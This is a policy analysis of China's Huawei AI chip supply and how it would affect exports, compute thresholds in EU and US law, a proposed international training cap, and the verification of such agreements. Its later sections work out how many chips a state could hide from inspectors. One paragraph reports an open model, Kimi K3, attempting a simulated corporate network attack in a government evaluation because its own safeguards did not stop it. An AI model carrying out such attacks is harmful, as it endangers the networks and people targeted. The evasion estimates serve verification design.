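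A sale to Malaysia would be weak evidence of Huawei's long-term capacity, because the 910C depends on a dwindling stock of foreign memory. Repeated deliveries of tens of thousands of chips containing Chinese-made memory would be better evidence. Before those deliveries began, waiting times for Chinese customers would probably shorten and Huawei would probably reverse its price rise. Chinese state banks might also begin lending to foreign buyers, but loans won't help until there are chips to deliver. Huawei has already offered Egypt its best available chip instead of an older one, which is one sign that larger exports may follow.

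### Huawei's record in telecoms

Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) compares Huawei's bid for AI data centres in Egypt to its earlier rise from little-known supplier to the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Chinese state banks supported that rise by lending foreign operators the money to buy Huawei's equipment.

Some of those buyers later had to remove the equipment. In 2020 Britain ordered its operators to take Huawei equipment out of their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American carriers replace Chinese equipment, then added about $3 billion in 2024 because the first sum wasn't enough. Many poorer countries kept Huawei's equipment, which was cheap and worked well.

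AI chips should be easier to replace than telecoms equipment because they sit in a few buildings instead of on thousands of masts, and owners usually want newer ones within about five years. A buyer leaving Huawei would still have to adapt any programs written for its software. Huawei's AI chips are also less competitive than its telecoms equipment, which could compete with Ericsson's and Nokia's on quality as well as price. To sell, the chips need a large discount or an unusually motivated buyer.

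### Most buyers want to run models, not train them

Huawei may not need to match Nvidia to win foreign customers. Most governments want to run existing models on their own data rather than train a leading one, and memory bandwidth often matters more for running models than peak arithmetic speed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that smaller states can realistically control how they run and deploy AI but can't train models at the leaders' pace.

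Buyers can download capable models for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit on ten Ascend chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each. The 1,408 training chips in the Egyptian bid could run about 70 copies with half their memory left free for users' requests, if Huawei's software supports the model. A 10^26 FLOP training run on the same chips would take about 15 years.

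Kimi K3 is well behind the best American models at some tasks. In a British and American government test cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Many government offices could work well with the weaker model. Exports still matter for governance because Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and the United States would have little control over a country that ran it on Chinese chips.

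American policy has given buyers another reason to want computing power of their own. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. After this, a government may prefer a weaker model running in its own data centre. But it could run that model on Nvidia chips too, and those would keep working if Washington later blocked further sales.

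Cheap, adequate chips would satisfy many buyers, but at the prices assumed here Huawei only matches Nvidia on memory bandwidth per dollar, and Nvidia has better software and far more chips. This is the main weakness in the case for early Chinese exports. Huawei's best prospects are buyers who can't get an American licence, distrust the United States, or receive a large Chinese discount. For now, these are probably a few small government projects. The United States could lose much of its leverage over them well before Huawei catches up.

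## What would a second chip supply do to compute thresholds?

Lawmakers set compute thresholds in operations, so a calculation on a Huawei chip counts the same as one on an Nvidia chip. The thresholds now in law apply to developers based on where they do business, and more Chinese chips would weaken them only indirectly. An international cap on training compute would be more vulnerable, because a country with enough chips of its own could exceed it or refuse to join.

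### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act places light duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

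California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations but keeps its strictest rules for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York and Illinois now use much the same definition, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. All three states mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, though Illinois also makes them hire outside evaluators.

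Congress has not enacted a federal threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The Trump administration already runs what amounts to a licensing system for advanced models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it had not published the rules by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models they cover.

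When the Biden administration set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more above 10^25, though the true numbers are probably higher because developers often keep their training compute secret. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

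### Developers the laws don't reach

Yicai notes that EU rules also cover foreign companies that supply AI systems to the European market. A Chinese company that trains a model on Ascend chips and sells access to it in Paris therefore has the same duties as an American one. If it trains a model only for Chinese users, European law doesn't apply, whether it uses Ascend or Nvidia chips.

Who makes the chips matters because the United States can attach conditions to the sale of Nvidia's chips or block it. With a large Chinese supply, more developers could exceed the thresholds without needing anything from the governments that set them. Those governments could still bar these developers from their markets, but that would do little harm to a company with no business there.

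A second chip supply also puts developers who obey strict laws at a greater competitive disadvantage. Current laws cost developers little. A 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour. If evaluations and paperwork cost $5 million, they would add less than 4 per cent.

Some of the bills in Congress could burden developers much more. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, may grow. A company under such a limit could lose ground to a foreign rival with its own chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification.

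### An agreed cap

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. Under their plan, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure new chips went only there. States would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. Developers could keep running existing models.

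Domestic reporting rules can be useful even if some foreign developers ignore them, but a cap meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model fails if one capable country doesn't join. Once China had an adequate supply of its own chips, the United States and its allies could no longer press it to accept a cap by refusing to sell it chips.

That would make a cap harder to negotiate, but not necessarily impossible. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. China's production would add a few large factories under one government, a much smaller problem than if advanced chipmaking spread to dozens of countries.

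### How many chips a large run needs

The compute used in a training run is

C = N × p × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If a developer used 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, the total would be

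100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is three times California's threshold and 30 times the EU's. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the run would still come to 2.3 × 10^26. The cluster's peak speed would be just under 10^20 operations a second, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible limit on a single cluster's capacity.

On paper, 100,000 H100-equivalents are about a ninth of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, but the share depends heavily on which of its chips can do the work.

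| Huawei chips counted | Output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Share needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 11% |
| Only those with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 500,000 | 20% |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 83% |

The last row describes a fully independent supply, and it leaves little room for production problems. But a run only occupies the chips for three months. The same cluster could complete four runs a year for several years, so China doesn't need to produce a new cluster for each model.

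The run would take about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, 24 times as many chips as Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra. Nobody has publicly shown that Ascends can train a model at that scale.

Nvidia's 2026 output would fill 230 clusters of this size, while Huawei's would fill fewer than nine. If Nvidia's output doubled every year and Huawei's grew 1.5-fold every year, Nvidia's lead would widen from 26-fold to about 62-fold in three years, while Huawei's output would rise from nearly nine clusters a year to 30. Because a threshold is a fixed amount, China can move further past every threshold now in law even as the United States increases its relative lead.

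### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, a developer who needs *C₀* today will need *C₀ / aᵗ* after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess as 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

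The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming a 90-day run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100-equivalents needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 32,500 | 3,250 | 325 |
| 60-fold | 32,500 | 540 | 9 |

At the middle rate, Huawei could supply a hundred times as many such runs in two years without making more chips than it does now, and at the highest rate, a small company could afford one.

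The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from a formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants. The researchers treated each year of progress as if it had multiplied N and D by fixed amounts. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so they could convert the result into a compute saving, which was about threefold each year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pretraining, not the later training that produces reasoning models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all about three or four times a year.

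The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later training. For each level of ability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted towards the levels the author considered most informative. The choice of average alone changes the estimate almost fourfold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200.

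Poor data add to the uncertainty. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and companies rarely publish their training compute, so some of these lines rest on only a few models. Epoch AI mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Researchers using more elaborate statistical models often assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could bias the result in either direction. Developers also tune their AI models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

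MIRI was measuring catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can match an existing model's ability with little compute. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for about 3 per cent of its training compute. Catch-up progress is the most relevant kind for judging how soon a Chinese developer could match an existing American model. But it may overstate how fast a global cap would lose its effect, because developers can't distil a large model that nobody has trained.

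### Raising or lowering the threshold

Some governments want to raise their thresholds so that their laws keep applying to only a few models. France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In the United States, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a federal official raise its threshold (Office of Rep. Trahan 2026, *Frontier Act Section by Section*).

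A cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. If the ability takes a tenth as much compute next year, the cap has to fall tenfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the rules, so someone with a small independent chip supply could break those rules. Barnett's plan restricts research for this reason, and he thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

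### Training in several places, and running models for longer

Developers usually train a large model in one place, but in distributed training they divide the work among several sites. If distributed training improves enough, a developer could exceed a compute cap by using many clusters that are each too small for the rules to cover. Governments could extend the rules to smaller clusters, but they would then have to monitor many more owners. Chinese production would make the cap even harder to enforce if it put many chips in places where other governments couldn't track them.

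Training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models give better answers when they spend longer on a question, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a few, as Barnett notes.

Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them, and even Huawei's 950PRs can help run them, despite their slow memory. If someone released a dangerous model for download, a cap on training would come too late, and governments would have to control even small clusters. A second chip supply would make such control very difficult long before it could support the largest training runs.

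### What a relative lead is still worth

The leader can often use a follower's better methods too, and with more chips. Some improvements also help more at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A 30-fold lead in compute therefore became a lead of about 124-fold, measured by the compute the older design would have needed. These were tiny models, and the same advantage may not appear in runs billions of times larger. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

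If both sides have equally good methods and the follower's compute stays the same, a G-fold lead in compute gives the leader a head start of ln G / ln a years. The 26-fold figure below is Nvidia's lead over Huawei in new output. The sixfold figure is Rhodium Group's estimate of the American lead in 2027 over all the compute Chinese firms can use, including foreign chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Head start with a 26-fold lead | With a 6-fold lead |
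|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 36 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 5 months |

Even a nine-month head start could be valuable. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems. With a head start, software companies can repair many such flaws before a rival has a similar model. A head start helps less with dangers that are hard to prepare for, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons. Epoch AI warns that if the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling, those novices could eventually train one themselves.

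## What would it do to the verification of agreements?

Before two rival governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were, what they were running and how many more its factories were making. Today the records of a few American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies contain much of this information. If China made most of its own chips, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to get it from Chinese factories. That would make a verification regime harder to negotiate, but it might not be much harder to run, because chip factories are among the easiest parts of the AI industry to monitor.

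Inspectors can treat the problem as a balance sheet:

hidden chips = S + M + P − R − D.

S is the country's stock when the agreement starts, M is what it imports, P is what its own factories make, R is what it destroys in front of inspectors, and D is what inspectors find at declared sites. If a country has no advanced factories, P is zero and sellers' records give a fair estimate of M. For a self-sufficient China, most of the uncertainty after the starting date would be in P.

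### Chips that leave no sales record

Nobody has a full inventory of the AI chips that would already exist when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

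Some methods of tracking chips stop working when a country makes its own. Ansari rates customs data analysis as one of the few tracking methods that governments could use today, but a chip made in Shanghai and installed in Inner Mongolia never passes through customs. Barnett suggests that supply-chain records could partly replace inspections of military sites, which states may refuse to open. This works much better if the military bought its chips from a foreign company.

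Outsiders also know about Huawei's output largely because it has used foreign parts. Epoch AI, for example, used the monthly revenue reports of two Samsung distributors to estimate how much memory Huawei smuggled. Outsiders will have fewer such clues once Huawei relies on Chinese memory.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient than H100s, so a data centre that uses them reaches this size with less computing power. If each Ascend 950 draws one kilowatt including cooling, a 10-megawatt site has the computing power of only 5,000 H100s.

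However, proposed limits are far lower than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require each country to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, list the chips by serial number where possible, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. About 32 Ascend 950s would reach the limit, and no satellite could find a cluster that small.

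Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Inspectors would locate each chip once, from a declared inventory or as it left the factory, and then keep monitoring it with cameras or features in the chip.

### Safeguards that only one side trusts

Inspectors could use security features built into chips to learn what the chips are running. Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. It also has a form of Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program examine secret data without showing it to the other party. More advanced versions of these features could count a chip's operations, confirm its location or shut it down when a licence expires.

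Checking a chip's location is the simplest of these. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The US government could require American designers to build in these features, but it could not require Huawei to do so. The Chinese government could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says Huawei has already worked on its own version of Confidential Computing. Trust would be the harder problem. Ansari argues that even a state could not realistically tamper with thousands of finished chips one by one, but that it could build a weakness into a whole production run.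 American inspectors would worry about such a weakness in Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chinese inspectors would worry about one in Nvidia's.

Timing is a problem too. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, when Huawei could be making a tenth as much compute as Nvidia. A safeguard found only in American chips would then miss a growing part of the world's supply.

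Devices outside the chip avoid much of this difficulty. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that take measures like power use. Both governments could examine the devices before installing them, and engineers could fit some versions to existing chips of any make. Scher and Thiergart thought one design for a secure monitoring processor could be ready in under two years.

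They also favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model but the groups can't easily train one together. Their example of a 128-chip group would be a poor basis for a treaty, because 128 Ascend 950s have the computing power of 64 H100s, while 128 average Nvidia chips made in 2026 have that of about 500. A fairer rule would limit each group's computing power. Huawei might still object, since it compensates for weak chips by linking thousands of them.

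Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. Different makes of chip can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the cluster would probably need Ascends as well as Nvidia chips.

Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer independently had an even chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 98 per cent of violations (1 − 0.5⁶), and the five that don't rely on chip features would catch 97 per cent, so losing one layer would make little difference.

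But a determined state could probably still get around all three technical layers, because they need years of further research. The other three layers would catch 88 per cent on the same assumptions, but these overstate their effectiveness, since whistleblowing and interviews both depend on staff being willing to talk.

Adding layers of verification doesn't help if they all cover the same place. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Close monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if chip factories could secretly supply undeclared ones.

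### Counting chips at the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten want inspectors to follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They consider this feasible because few companies make the main parts and machines, but the companies they list are Nvidia's suppliers. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would also need access to SMIC, CXMT, XMC, Chinese packaging companies and Huawei's new factories.

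They would also have to choose carefully what to count. SMIC makes phone processors and AI chips with the same advanced processes. If inspectors lost track of 5 per cent of the monthly capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, the missing 3,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 900,000 Ascend 950s a year at the yields assumed earlier. A small error in the wafer count could therefore mean a far larger error in the AI chip count.

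Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a tighter check on chip production while HBM is scarce. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needs four stacks, so 400,000 stacks can make at most 100,000 chips. But this count would leave out the 950PR, which uses slower memory.

Inspectors could probably count chips best at final testing, by recording a serial number for each finished chip. They would also have to monitor the rejected dies. If 35 per cent of dies work, a factory discards nearly two for every good one, so a small error in the reported yield could hide many chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues guards against a similar problem with broken chips by counting them as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

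### What a 5 per cent error could hide

Suppose that inspectors can account for a country's yearly production only to within 5 per cent, and that its government hides as many chips as that margin allows. If the country makes Q H100-equivalents a year, the number hidden after T years is

0.05 × Q × T.

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. If it could hide 5% of that output, it could hide 44,000 a year, or 132,000 over three years. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million a year, and hiding the same share for three years would give it a hidden stock of 1.8 to 2.7 million.

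| Accuracy of the count | Hidden after three years at 2026 output | Hidden after three years at projected 2030 output |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 132,000 | 1.8–2.7 million |
| Within 1% | 26,000 | 360,000–540,000 |
| Within 0.1% | 2,600 | 36,000–54,000 |

Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI compute, so including the other Chinese companies would raise the first figure to about 165,000. But the formula assumes that every error favours the cheat, and honest mistakes would partly cancel out. If each year's error were independent and typically about 5 per cent, the total error after three years at 2026 output would typically be around 76,000.

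A cluster of 132,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It would take just over five hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Built from Ascend 950s, the cluster would draw more than 250 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide in one place. Splitting it across smaller sites would make it harder to find, but would also make it harder to train a single model.

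At Huawei's 2026 output, the roughly one million existing chips that nobody can trace are probably a bigger problem than errors in counting its new ones. By 2030, the counting errors could be the bigger problem.

China would have more to fear from the same percentage error. Over three years at Nvidia's 2026 output, the error would come to 3.45 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Huawei will make this year. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand at least as much access to factories in Taiwan and the United States as American inspectors had in China.

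To keep the hidden stock below 10,000 H100-equivalents for three years, inspectors would need an accuracy of about 0.4 per cent at Huawei's 2026 output and 0.02 to 0.03 per cent at its projected 2030 output. Estimates based on electricity, wafers or company accounts won't be nearly that accurate. Inspectors would have to record chips one by one, which is at least possible. Nuclear inspectors have a harder job at plants that reprocess spent fuel, where they must measure plutonium dissolved in liquid.

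### Why a factory is hard to hide

A factory for advanced chips would be harder to hide than a data centre, which needs a building, chips and power. The factory would need billions of dollars' worth of machines, a steady supply of specialised materials and thousands of workers, any of whom might reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a secret factory infeasible today and expect that to remain true for some years. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that made chips more advanced than 14 nanometres. Even if China doubled its share of them, inspectors could still visit them all.

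Monitoring production also makes the search for old chips easier. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Any they miss will become outdated and wear out, and their owner can't replace them.

As a last resort, governments could shut any factory that inspectors can't monitor, and satellite images and electricity use would show whether it had stopped. This would be drastic for China, because SMIC's advanced factories also make its phone chips.

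Some evidence that inspectors could use will disappear as China replaces foreign suppliers. SMIC still prints its most advanced chips on ASML's machines, and ASML knows how many it has sold. Once Chinese companies make advanced lithography machines in quantity, which is unlikely before the 2030s, inspectors will have to count those machines too. An agreement would be easier to verify if inspectors started while ASML's records still covered most of SMIC's equipment.

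Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. One precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Under it, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The missiles were much larger and fewer than AI chips, but the treaty shows that rivals can accept permanent inspectors at a sensitive factory.

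### New factories in Japan and other allied countries

Other countries besides China are adding production. Rapidus, a Japanese foundry founded in 2022 with heavy state support, plans to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027, and TSMC is expanding in Arizona. Each new factory adds a place to inspect and a source of counting errors, and gives another government a say in how the rules work.

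Even so, a factory like Rapidus's adds much less uncertainty than a Chinese one. Rapidus uses EUV machines from ASML, and any AI chips it made would probably need memory from the same three companies that supply Nvidia, so outsiders could check its figures against its suppliers' records. Barnett recommends letting chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that are likely to accept verification. Japan fits that description well, since it already accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants. The rule would matter more for countries that are close to neither the United States nor China.

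Allied factories could also help with a diplomatic problem. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and would not accept as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If more production moved to Japan and the United States, less of the chip count would depend on that workaround.

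### Would China agree more readily with its own chips?

A self-sufficient China would have little use for Belfield's offer of chips in return for inspections. If access to chips were the only reason to sign, an agreement would become much less likely.

There is also a case that independence would help. A government that depends on American chips has to consider what happens if an agreement collapses, because the United States could resume training at once and cut off its supplies. Suppose that V is the value to a government of mutual limits while they last, q is the chance that the other side breaks them, L is the loss if that happens, and N is the value of carrying on with no agreement. The government should sign if

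V − q × L > N.

If a country makes its own chips, L falls, because it could resume training without anyone's permission. But N rises, because the country can do more without an agreement. Making its own chips therefore makes China more willing to sign only if the first effect is larger. That seems most likely if Chinese leaders believe an unrestrained race would be dangerous even for the winner, since more chips would then add little to N. If they think China can win the race, having domestic chip factories will make them less willing to accept limits.

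The United States has less need of a treaty while it can hold China back by refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines. As it loses that power, its N falls and mutual limits look better by comparison.

Two countries that each make chips would also find it easier to design equal terms. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets the producers switch the chips off remotely. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues instead gives the United States and China equal vetoes, and inspectors from both would have to give written approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

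Past arms agreements give some support to both sides of the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built a comparable force. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and once it had left, its own shipyards could build whatever it could afford. A country that abandoned an AI agreement could start misusing its monitored chips the same day, whoever had made them. But only a country with its own chip factories could count on getting more.
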